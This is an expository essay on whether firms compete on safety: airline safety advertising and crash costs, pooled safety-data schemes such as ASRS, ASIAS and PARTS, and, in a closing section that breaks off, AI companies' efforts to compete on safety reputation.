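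A passenger who remembered these campaigns could reasonably take a safety advertisement as a sign of trouble. This reverses Grossman's argument that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who says nothing. When all airlines are silent about safety, passengers can't infer anything about a particular airline from its silence, and an airline that advertises its safety looks as if it has a problem to explain.

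Kiwi's record also illustrates a statistical problem, since an airline can go a long time without a crash by luck. Suppose that two airlines each make a million flights a year for ten years. One has a fatal crash once in 10 million flights on average, and the other once in 20 million, so the second is twice as safe. After ten years, the safer airline will have had fewer fatal crashes only about 47% of the time. The two will tie about 35% of the time, usually because neither has crashed, and in the remaining 18% the safer airline will have had more. So even when statisticians can't tell two airlines' records apart, one airline may be safer than the other.

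Larger groups of flights give clearer results. Savage quotes figures from Arnold Barnett's 2010 paper, which identifies a middle group of countries, including Singapore, South Korea, Brazil and China, between the traditional first-world countries and the least safe developing ones. The death risk in this middle group was about 1 in 2 million per flight, seven times that of the safest group. Barnett found highly significant differences between the three groups but no significant differences within them. An airline from the safest group could honestly advertise on this basis, though the claim would be about its country rather than the airline itself. On routes where airlines from different groups compete, Savage leaves open whether passengers take the difference into account and whether the less safe airline has to charge lower fares.

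Airlines hint at safety with pictures of pilots and words such as "experience" and "reliability". They may also hope that good service will lead passengers to assume good maintenance. For large airlines, that inference is doubtful. Rhoades and Waguespack, whose work Savage summarises, found no correlation between service complaints and a broad measure of safety at nine major American airlines from 1991 to 1997. At 21 regional airlines, however, more complaints were associated with more safety incidents. A later study found a link for the ten largest airlines too, but its data came only from 2001, a very unusual year for aviation.

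### Crandall's challenge and the gentlemen's agreement

In 1991 the head of American Airlines, Robert Crandall, told a meeting of advertisers that his company was ready to compete on safety. He wanted the industry to drop the idea that airlines may compete on "the thickness of their ham sandwiches" but that discussing the quality of their maintenance is impolite. He claimed that American had already prepared storyboards for a commercial in case the FAA began to publish figures for individual airlines. The FAA still doesn't rank airlines by safety, and American never made the commercial.

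Crandall's plan depended on the FAA measuring safety first. The agency would have had to choose between crash records, which mostly reflect luck, and maintenance standards, whose effect on safety no one can quantify. Airlines might also have begun working to improve their scores on the chosen measure rather than their actual safety.

"Fly the Branded Skies" argues that it was better that the commercial was never made. Airlines all benefit from a safer industry, so they have reason to share what they learn from accidents, but they might share less if safety became a way to win customers. The economic theory predicts this trade-off. But the FAA never published the rankings, so nobody can compare how much airlines shared before and after publication, and the argument remains a reasonable guess.

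The custom was still in force almost twenty years later. In *Gentlemen's Agreement*, Voss (2010) wrote that airlines had always had an understanding not to criticize one another's safety efforts. William Voss was then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, which works to improve aviation safety worldwide. He thought the custom might soon end.

Many leading airlines went far beyond what regulators required, but Voss worried that an airline doing only the minimum could charge less and threaten to drive them out of business. Passengers had no reason to pay the leading airlines' higher fares if no one would say publicly that those airlines were safer. Voss did not expect regulators to raise the minimum to the leading airlines' level. Many countries require the benefits of a new safety rule to outweigh its costs, and flying had become so safe that a new rule was unlikely to prevent an accident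 soon enough to pass that test. He wanted the industry to set higher standards jointly and publicly, and to name the companies that refused to follow them.

Voss's proposal would let airlines differ on whether they meet a shared standard, without each inventing a measure that suits it. Airlines already had a similar system, since an airline must pass a safety audit to join their trade body, the International Air Transport Association. Others in the industry were more attached to the old custom of not competing on safety. Aboulafia (2020), in *The Aviation Industry Can't Give In to the Temptation to Compete*, urged companies to keep to it during the coronavirus pandemic.

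It is hard to say how much the custom itself matters, because airlines that can't prove they are safer and fear scaring people would mostly keep quiet about safety without any agreement. The dispute between American and United is the clearest sign that the custom has some effect of its own. American evidently thought its advertisement was worth running, but stopped after United objected.

### Four engines against two

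Aircraft makers have been more willing than airlines to advertise safety. In 1999 Airbus ran a campaign that emphasised the safety of its four-engined A340 on routes across the Pacific. The competing Boeing 777 has two engines and must follow rules known as ETOPS, which limit how far a twin-engined aircraft may fly from an airport where it could land if an engine failed.

FlightGlobal's *Continental boss hits out at Airbus A340/ETOPS campaign* reported that Gordon Bethune, the chief executive of Continental Airlines, publicly attacked the campaign. Airlines are the customers an aircraft maker most needs to please, and those that fly twin-engine jets across oceans have to sell seats on them to the people who read the advertisements.

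Airbus returned to the theme at the Farnborough air show in 2002 with the slogan "4 engines 4 long haul". It appeared on a huge billboard beside the flightline, on an engine of a Virgin Atlantic A340-600 and in the press. Flight International reported that Virgin's chairman, Richard Branson, described it as a $5 million campaign. The slogan didn't mention safety, but anyone who remembered the 1999 campaign would have understood the implication.

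Boeing's vice-president of marketing, Randy Baseler, replied that the A340 had "twice as many turnbacks and diversions" as the 777. He added that it burned 20% more fuel per passenger, so the slogan should be "four engines for the oil companies". Sources at American engine makers told Flight International that the campaign raised serious questions about the use of safety in marketing. All these critics had a commercial interest in twin-engined aircraft or in avoiding the subject of safety.

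Airbus and Boeing could both have been right, because they were counting different things. Let $p$ be the chance that any one engine fails during a flight, and suppose that engines fail independently. The chances are then roughly:

| | Two engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| At least one engine fails | $2p$ | $4p$ |
| Every engine fails | $p^2$ | $p^4$ |

An aircraft with four engines has twice as many engine failures as a twin, which would fit Baseler's figure if engine trouble caused most of the diversions. The four-engined aircraft is also far less likely to lose all its power. If $p$ were, for illustration, 1 in 100,000, a twin would lose both engines once in 10 billion flights, while the chance of a four-engined aircraft losing all four would be too small to matter in practice.

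Airbus's advantage is tiny in absolute terms, although the ratio is enormous. A risk of 1 in 10 billion is about 0.14% of the death risk of 1 in 14 million that Barnett calculated for first-world airlines. On these figures, extra engines would remove almost none of the danger of flying. The calculation slightly understates the risk for twin-engined aircraft, because the surviving engine has to work harder, perhaps for hours, until the aircraft lands. It also understates the risk for four-engined aircraft, because bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake can stop every engine at once.

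Boeing's figure didn't measure safety either. A crew that turns back with a faulty engine has usually avoided an accident, and a cautious airline may turn back more often than a careless one. A fair comparison would have counted serious accidents from any cause on similar long routes. Neither company offered one in this exchange, and such accidents are so rare that the comparison might have been inconclusive.

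Engine count was still a clever thing to advertise, because passengers can see it. People seem to judge aircraft by such features. In a survey by the passengers' association IAPA, described in *Research shows*, passengers generally felt that larger jets were safer, up to twin-aisle aircraft with 450 seats, but were more wary of planned jets with over 500. Savage reports that people also believe, "rightly or wrongly", that small regional jets are less safe than large ones and have less experienced pilots. This belief matters on routes such as Chicago to New York, where a Delta affiliate with small jets entered a market that United and American had long dominated. A company that advertises a visible feature can win customers without making them safer, and its competitors learn nothing new from the advertisement.

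### What a crash costs an airline

Even if passengers can't judge safety in advance, they might avoid an airline after a crash. Losing customers would matter to the airline because insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident but not the lost business. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared American airlines' traffic after crashes with estimates of what it would have been without them. They found little or no effect before the industry was deregulated in 1978, and only weak evidence of one afterwards.

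According to Savage, the same study, which covered 1960 to 1985, found a temporary fall equal to about 10 to 15% of one month's traffic. That is around 1% of a year's traffic. His summary sounds firmer than the original abstract, which describes the evidence of a response to recent crashes as weak.

Regulation may explain why passengers reacted so little in the earlier years. Until 1978 the government decided which airlines could fly which routes and controlled their fares. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that in 1958 one airline effectively had a monopoly in 23 of the hundred largest city-pair markets, and two airlines shared another 57. Passengers worried about one airline's safety therefore often had at most one other airline to choose from.

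Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. In a 2003 study that Savage also describes, Wong and Yeh used data from 1981 to 1999 and found that an airline's monthly traffic fell by about 22% for an average of two and a half months after a crash. The total loss was about 55% of one month's traffic, roughly four or five times the American estimate.

These studies may understate how far passengers' trust falls, because an airline that has had a crash can cut its fares to fill seats. FlightGlobal quotes advice that such airlines "buy your customers back" with discounts and offer travel agents an extra 1% commission for 30 to 45 days. China Airlines offered some agents an incentive after one of its accidents. But the company also pointed out that typhoons and an earlier disaster at Qiandao Lake had reduced its traffic, so a study that blamed the crash for the whole fall would have overstated its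 effect.

The pattern is similar across countries. In *The Effects of the Occurrence of Aviation Accidents on Air Passengers*, Liang, Prommawin and Thanabordeekij (2023) analysed 169 countries from 1970 to 2020 and found that accidents were associated with fewer passengers, but less serious incidents were associated with more. Such incidents surely don't attract people to flying. More likely, countries with more flights have both more passengers and more incidents, which makes the accident result harder to interpret.

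An airline with repeated crashes may lose much more than these averages suggest. Savage wonders whether there is a number of crashes after which the public sees an airline as notorious. Two crashes by TransAsia Airways, a Taiwanese carrier, provided an unplanned test. Suzuki, Phun and Yai (2018) were surveying people in Taiwan about the first, in July 2014, when the second happened in February 2015, so they could compare answers from before and after it. They argue that people's reasons for choosing an airline change when one carrier has frequent accidents. However, their survey measured people's intentions, and travellers frightened by a crash may still book the cheapest seat six months later.

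### Reading a crash in the share price

Share prices give another measure of what a crash costs, and they react within hours. Researchers use them in an event study, which estimates how far a company's shares moved beyond what the rest of the market would explain. First they look at a period before the crash and work out how the company's shares usually move with the market. Then they subtract the expected return from the actual one:

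$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market. $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how the company's shares usually behave, and $AR_{it}$ is the abnormal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and many crashes, then check whether the total is larger than the shares' ordinary ups and downs.

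TransAsia's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day of its second crash, according to Fortune's *Second fatal crash in a year puts harsh spotlight on TransAsia* (2015). If the market had fallen by 1% that day and TransAsia's shares usually moved by the same percentage as the market, the abnormal return would have been about −6%. Even after the fall, the shares were 20% above their level after the first crash. Either investors had not given up on the airline or good news had outweighed the crash, and a single share price is not enough to tell which.

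Borenstein and Zimmerman found that American airlines' loss of stock market value after an accident was statistically significant but quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in share prices after accidents but attributed them to short-term traders. They concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to be safer. That conclusion may be too strong, since a manager who owns shares will notice a fall whatever its cause. Still, short-term traders are unlikely to change how an airline maintains its aircraft.

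If the market's penalty is small and comes late, an airline short of money has some reason to risk it. Nancy Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had somewhat more accidents fits this, although the result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers normally prefer. The Canadian study found the opposite for profit margins, but it also found that smaller airlines had fewer accidents when they spent more on maintenance. That finding is a more direct reason to worry about maintenance cuts, at least at small airlines.

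Market penalties of this size can't explain why flying is so safe. Government inspection probably explains much of it. Borenstein and Rose point out that Congress left the FAA's safety rules in place when it let airlines set their own fares and routes.

### Whether rivals gain or lose

A crash can send an airline's passengers to its rivals or frighten them away from all airlines. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics* calls the first a competitive effect and the second contagion. The average movement in rivals' share prices shows only which effect is larger, and an average near zero could result from two strong effects that cancel out.

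Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate them. An airline that flies the same routes as the one that crashed can pick up its passengers, while an airline that flies elsewhere can't. Both suffer if people stop flying. They therefore measured how much each rival's market overlapped with that of the crash airline and estimated an equation of this form:

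$$AR_i = a + b \times \text{overlap}_i$$

The constant $a$ is the abnormal return of a rival with no overlap, so it measures fear of flying in general. The slope $b$ measures switching. With illustrative values of −1% for $a$ and 4% for $b$, a rival with no shared markets would lose 1%, one with an overlap of a quarter would break even, and one with an overlap of a half would gain 1%. Evidence from the United States between 1978 and 1996 supported both effects, so a crash could help an airline's closest competitors while hurting more distant ones.

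*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* reports that rival airlines' shares fell after crashes with many deaths but rose after crashes with few. People seem to blame the airline after a small accident, but a large one, with days of news coverage, may make them reconsider flying at all.

In Taiwan, Wong and Yeh found that after an airline had a crash, its competitors' traffic temporarily fell by about 5%. Fear of flying must have outweighed any gain from passengers who switched airlines. Traffic is more direct evidence of what passengers did than share prices are, but this finding comes from one small market where a single crash may dominate the news.

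The Taiwanese figure gives a rough idea of what one airline would save by preventing another's crash. If the 5% fall in competitors' traffic lasted two and a half months, as long as the fall at the airline that crashed, each competitor would lose about 12.5% of a month's traffic, or 1% of a year's. Profit would fall by a larger percentage, because an airline saves very little by flying with a seat empty. An airline that normally kept 5% of its revenue as profit could lose about a fifth of its profit for the year.

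The leader in the earlier example would not have given away its know-how to avoid a loss of that size. But mainstream airlines have hardly any visible lead to protect, so even this modest spillover could make helping a competitor worthwhile.

The exceptions complicate the case for sharing safety records. According to the results on overlap and severity, an airline may gain from a minor crash at the competitor whose routes are most like its own. That competitor probably also flies similar aircraft into the same airports, so the two would have the most to learn from each other's records. Neither can know in advance whether the next accident will be minor, so both still have a reason to share.

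## Schemes in which competitors pool safety data

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 two months later. The pilots told United, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to share the information with other airlines. AOPA, a pilots' association, adds that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. On these accounts, the warning never reached TWA because nobody had set up a way to pass it on, which is a simpler problem than rivalry between airlines.

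The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of it because the FAA can also fine them or suspend their licences. In April 1976, the FAA and NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA receives the reports, and AOPA describes its role as a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who police aviation.

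### One report, from cockpit to newsletter

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures to the end of 2023, describes what happens to a report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone crews can file one. Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain at Los Angeles misreads a painted marking and enters pavement closed to aircraft. (The pilot is invented, but ASRS issued a notice about markings at that airport in 2023.) She describes the mistake on a form and sends it to NASA online or by post.

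Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If the air traffic controller has reported the same event, they combine the two accounts into one record. An analyst may call the pilot to clarify a point. NASA then sends her back the strip from the top of the form, which has her name, her address and the date, and keeps no copy. The analysts remove every other identifying detail, including the name of the airline, and destroy the original report.

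The strip is the pilot's proof that she filed, and she may need it. If the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence provided that:

- she broke the rule by accident,
- the event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unqualified or incompetent,
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years, and
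- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Federal regulations also bar the FAA, with some exceptions, from using the report itself against the person who filed it. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passed reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. The protection therefore mainly covers near misses and honest mistakes.

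An analyst who sees a continuing hazard sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In the Los Angeles case, the airport replied that the area met standards but said it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. An inspector checking only for violations would have had no reason to object to the old marking.

Other airlines can read the anonymous record in a public database, or an excerpt in *CALLBACK*, a free monthly newsletter with more than 33,000 email subscribers. They can also ask NASA's staff to search the database, although airlines made only 43 such requests in the ten years to 2023. An airline doesn't have to contribute anything to use the database.

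It is also the pilot, rather than the airline, who decides whether to share. She gets the legal protection, and her employer's competitors can learn from her report. This avoids most of the problem in the economic model, where a firm considers its own profit before sharing what it knows.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Its reports can't be used to measure how often incidents happen, because people choose what to report and have a legal incentive to report their own violations. Reports rose from about 90,000 in 2014 to 106,000 in 2023, which may mean only that more people knew about the system. AOPA credits ASRS reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential talk at critical stages of a flight.

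### Flight data and joint decisions

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report safety problems, and some of those reports also go to ASRS. Pilots can report only what they notice, but aircraft also record a great deal that pilots miss. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme, an airline analyses data from its ordinary flights, and may find, for example, that its crews often approach a certain runway too fast. With data from only its own flights, the airline can't tell whether the problem lies with its crews or with the runway.

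The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) addresses this by combining data from competing airlines. It began in 2007, with the non-profit MITRE Corporation as the independent third party. According to NHTSA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), its members in April 2016 were 45 airlines, 20 corporate operators, two manufacturers and two maintenance organisations. It drew on about 185 sources, and the participating operators accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations, so hardly any airline could benefit from the pool without adding to it.

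Another body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), decides what to do about the problems. Matthews (2007), in *A Stellar CAST*, describes how a White House commission created in August 1996 set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. CAST formed in 1997 to pursue a similar goal. Its members include the FAA and NASA, aircraft makers, a pilots' union and airline trade associations. They decide by consensus, and airlines carry out the decisions voluntarily. ASIAS then tracks whether the measures are working.

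SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* reports that CAST and similar teams have since moved into a new structure, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### How much of the 83% is due to sharing

The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary, which dates the fall to 2007, credits it to CAST's safety measures. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* more cautiously credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA's fact sheet credits CAST with the whole 83% in one passage and credits it along with other factors in another.

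Flying was also becoming safer in the rest of the world. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the worldwide risk of death for a passenger as one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. That is a fall of

$$1 - \frac{2.7}{7.9} = 0.66$$

or 66%. Suppose that without CAST the US risk would have fallen by the same proportion. It would then have gone from 100 to 34, but it actually went to 17, so CAST and anything else peculiar to the United States would have halved the risk that remained. This is a crude estimate. The worldwide figures include American flights, and other countries may have adopted CAST's measures, so the comparison could understate what CAST did. It could also overstate it, because the campaign began after what Matthews calls a crisis. If the starting figure includes unusually bad years, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Oster, Strong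 and Zorn also write that safety gains have come from many sources, and they begin with technological improvements in aircraft and avionics.

The dates are another reason to doubt that pooled data contributed much. ASIAS started in 2007, when the 83% fall was nearly over. In its early years CAST mostly studied past accidents, and official investigators publish their findings about those. So the fall is evidence that it helps when competitors agree on what to fix first, but very little evidence that pooling private flight data helps. Airlines can accept such an agreement relatively easily, since each one that pays for a safety measure can expect its competitors to pay too.

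CAST's next goal was to halve the risk between 2010 and 2025. By then accidents were few and had no common causes, so CAST needed data from flights on which nothing had gone wrong. Pooling therefore became more important, although its benefits were harder to prove with so few accidents.

### Car makers copy the airlines

Car makers began to pool safety data after repeated trouble with their regulator. In January 2016, 18 of them signed the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Proactive Safety Principles* (2016), promising among other things to examine whether aviation's anonymous reporting could work for cars. NHTSA's *Proactive Safety Principles* (2017), a review of the first year, calls the agreement a response to "unprecedented recall and enforcement activity". Autoblog's *18 automakers agree new safety pact* (2016) noted that the agreement might prevent stricter regulation. Joan Claybrook,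 a former head of NHTSA, called the principles "toothless" in a statement published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016).

The promise about aviation led to talks between NHTSA and MITRE in 2016, and in 2018 car makers, NHTSA and MITRE formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* says the partners modelled it on ASIAS. The Department of Transportation pays for all of PARTS.

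The car makers give MITRE a list of the vehicles they have sold and the driver-assistance features on each one. MITRE uses vehicle identification numbers to match the list with police crash reports. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, November 2025) used data from nine companies on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and reports of 21.2 million crashes from sixteen states. MITRE matched 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, of which 2.1 million had been in a relevant type of crash.

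Nobody knows how far each of those cars had travelled, so PARTS needed another way to allow for the amount of driving. It used the cars that someone else had hit from behind. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car is about to run into something, shouldn't affect how often this happens. Let $A$ be the number of cars that ran into the car in front and $C$ the number hit from behind. With 1 for cars that have the feature and 0 for those that don't, its effectiveness is

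$$E = 1 - \frac{A_1/C_1}{A_0/C_0}$$

For example, if cars without the feature caused 600 such crashes for every 1,000 times they were hit, and cars with it caused 300, the feature would have cut these crashes by half. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
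|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking, hitting the car in front | 49.1% fewer (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% fewer (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% fewer (36.2–46.9) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, hitting one of them | 8.5% fewer (3.6–13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% fewer (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% fewer (1.5–17.8) |
| Lane warning, lane keeping and lane centring together, leaving the road | 4.4% fewer (1.3–7.4) | 10.6% fewer (4.9–15.9) | 12% fewer (0.9–21.2) |

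Automatic emergency braking has improved. It cut front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021–2023. The estimated reduction in serious and fatal crashes rose from 36.1% to 44.3%, but that change could be due to chance. The systems may be less effective in the worst crashes because these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

A lane departure warning on its own made no clear difference. The table may understate how well lane features work when they are on, because many drivers switch them off and PARTS knew only whether a car was built with them.

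### What the car makers kept out

Car makers that advertise safety could agree to this because the data reveal little about what makes one company's system better than another's. Any customer can already find out from a dealer which cars have automatic braking. PARTS did not compare braking systems that use only a camera with those that add radar, and it had no data on how each maker had tuned its system. The makers also gave the study no crash tests, software or customer complaints.

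PARTS publishes no results for individual companies. MITRE gives every member the combined results and each car maker a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average. The Department of Transportation sees only the combined results, according to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025). A company with weak brakes can find out that it is below average, but not which competitors have better brakes. Customers don't learn which company is ahead, so the pool doesn't threaten any company's lead.

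Car makers also needed each other's data. Only 1,064 of the cars with automatic braking had been the striking car in a serious or fatal crash, an average of about 118 for each of the nine companies. Even with all nine companies' data combined, PARTS could not produce a reliable estimate for fatal crashes alone. Volvo's airbag trial in the 1970s also had too little data, with only one deployment.

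Airlines have another reason to pool safety data, because one airline's crash can scare passengers away from the others. Car makers lack this incentive, since hardly anyone gives up driving after reading about a car crash. They pooled data because they were worried about the regulator.

Eleven of the 18 companies that signed the 2016 principles have joined PARTS. The other seven are BMW, Jaguar Land Rover, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo. This list is weak evidence that firms with the strongest safety reputations stay out to protect them. It includes Volvo and Tesla, but six of the seven are European brands, most of them with fairly small American sales, and Subaru, whose dealers reported higher sales after good crash-test results, is a member. The absent companies can also read the published findings for free, so they mainly miss the private comparison and a vote on what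 to study.

### Crash reports without the story

NHTSA has a second source of data on driver assistance, which is mandatory crash reports. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* is the latest version of an order first issued in 2021. It requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without a human driver, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies that don't report can face penalties.

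NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name on them, but the company may claim that parts are confidential business information. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) lists the three fields that qualified from early on:

- the version of the automated system,
- whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and
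- the narrative, which describes what happened.

A competitor trying to avoid the same crash would probably want exactly these three redacted items. NHTSA still receives them, but redaction keeps the public and other companies from learning from them.

Each company chooses whether to claim confidentiality, and Tesla is the best-known one that does. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that the company "blacks out almost everything", and the site's journalists have been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news. "Almost everything" is probably too strong, since only three fields can be kept confidential, but a crash report without them doesn't explain much. The redactions don't show whether Tesla is protecting its engineering or protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity.

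The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, streamlined the reporting but left the three fields unchanged. It also changed how NHTSA counts crashes, because some companies had been reporting Level 2 systems as fully automated ones and vice versa. In September 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes.

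In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend the reporting programme. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the extension but objected to the redactions, especially those of the narrative. In a Consumer Reports survey that January, 89% of Americans said self-driving companies should have to report their crashes to regulators.

Other federal policy that year was inconsistent. On 26 June NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Four weeks later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives", as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. NHTSA took a smaller step on 30 July, announcing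 that it will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather industry data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

### Design features that recur

ASRS publishes accounts of incidents with the company's name removed. Under the crash-reporting order, the company's name is published, but the company can redact the description of what happened. This difference follows fairly directly from how each arrangement treats the people who supply the data.

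| | ASRS | ASIAS | PARTS | Crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | NASA | MITRE | MITRE | The regulator |
| Are contributors named? | No | No | Only as members, with no individual results | Yes |
| What protects them | Immunity from most penalties | Non-punitive use of the data | Combined results, and no access for the regulator to a company's data | Confidentiality for three fields |
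| Is reporting compulsory? | No | No | No | Yes |

Having a third party hold the data seems to matter most when the regulator can punish contributors. The FAA ran its own reporting programme for less than a year before NASA took over the reports, and NHTSA turned to MITRE, a non-profit that the FAA already used. MITRE can't fine car makers and doesn't compete with them.

Anonymity limits what researchers can learn from pooled data. PARTS reports on a class of vehicle only if at least three companies make models in it, so that readers can't work out which company's results they are. For pedestrian braking, it also had to compare two broad groups of model years instead of three narrower ones, partly to keep the companies anonymous. This may have hidden an improvement in the newest cars. ASRS can't reopen an old case, because NASA has destroyed the original report and no longer knows whom to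 contact.

Companies can join PARTS without risking their reputations because it doesn't rank its members. But this also means buyers learn that automatic braking works, not which company's works best. The members are unlikely to change this because PARTS acts only when all of them agree, so any company could block a study it expected to do badly in.

Legal protection works best when it covers the person with the most to lose. A pilot who makes a mistake risks her licence if she says nothing and the FAA finds out, so the protection she gets by reporting to ASRS makes it in her own interest to report. A company filing under the crash-reporting order gets no such protection. A candid narrative could help the other side in a lawsuit and won't bring any leniency from NHTSA, so the company has a strong reason to redact it.

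The voluntary schemes also depend on a regulator that could act without them. The FAA excludes reckless behaviour and falsified records from its leniency, and since 2018 it has required most commercial airlines to run formal safety management systems. The car makers agreed to explore pooling safety data only after record recalls and enforcement. Even then, they pooled the data that were easiest to give up, and NHTSA had to use its legal powers to get crash reports on automated driving.

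## How AI companies compete on safety reputation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants AI companies to compete on safety. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of the company's values and adds that "the market agrees". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the plan is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others start to compete on safety too. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards for fear of losing to rivals with weaker ones.

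The argument has three premises:

1. A company known for safety attracts customers, staff or the trust of regulators.
2. Its rivals notice what they are losing.
3. They copy its safety practices to catch up.

The first and third premises are in tension. In Savage's model, the safer firm earns more because its rival is less safe, so a leader loses those extra earnings if everyone copies its practices. Anthropic would have to keep finding new practices, or care enough about its rivals' safety to accept earning less. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one, so it may be willing to do that.

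Before Anthropic existed, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but each has a reason not to be. They argued that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other and share both the gains from success and the harm from failure. It is also easier when a company gains little by breaking an agreement and loses little if a rival breaks one.

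Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, was more encouraging. Hunt found little sign of a race to the bottom, because aviation companies had been slow to put AI into safety-critical systems. But aviation regulators have to certify those systems before passengers fly with them, while American AI companies largely decide for themselves when a model is ready to release.

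### What a safety reputation brings

The evidence that customers reward safety is weak. Anthropic gives no figures to support "the market agrees". It was doing well by September 2026, when Karpf (2026) described it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a public share sale on the way. But customers may choose Claude because it is good at their work, and Anthropic's safety reputation may have little to do with it. Duong and Scott could isolate the effect of a safety award on car sales because the award's requirements changed while the cars stayed the same. A similar study of AI would need buyers choosing between models of equal ability and price.

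Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, an unsigned summary of Axios reporting, says that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. This shows that people may reward a company for taking a stand, but downloads don't measure how many people paid. The dispute had also put Anthropic in the news, and users could learn very little from it about how safe Claude was.

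Staff may influence AI companies more than customers do. The blogger thezvi quotes Amodei, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on how Anthropic uses recruitment to put pressure on its competitors. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media have a similar effect only "sometimes".

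The argument is plausible, because AI researchers can judge a company's safety work better than most customers and are hard to replace. But the evidence is the recollection of one employer who has told recruits what to say. As thezvi points out, a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name a safety practice whether or not it was the deciding factor. Rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, though that mistake would probably make them safer.

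Employees who care about safety can also damage a company's reputation. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful will employ many who notice when it isn't. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits a tweet by Jacob Coxon and his resignation from Anthropic with helping to make AI safety a mainstream concern in 2026.

Regulators' trust has brought companies little in Washington. Anthropic (2026) admits that government action on AI safety has been slow and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In September President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). California, New York and the European Union have been more receptive, and now require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic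 says voluntary policies like its own helped shape those rules. A company whose practice becomes law has less to change than its competitors. Volvo also had this advantage when American regulators required shoulder belts.

### The first safety frameworks

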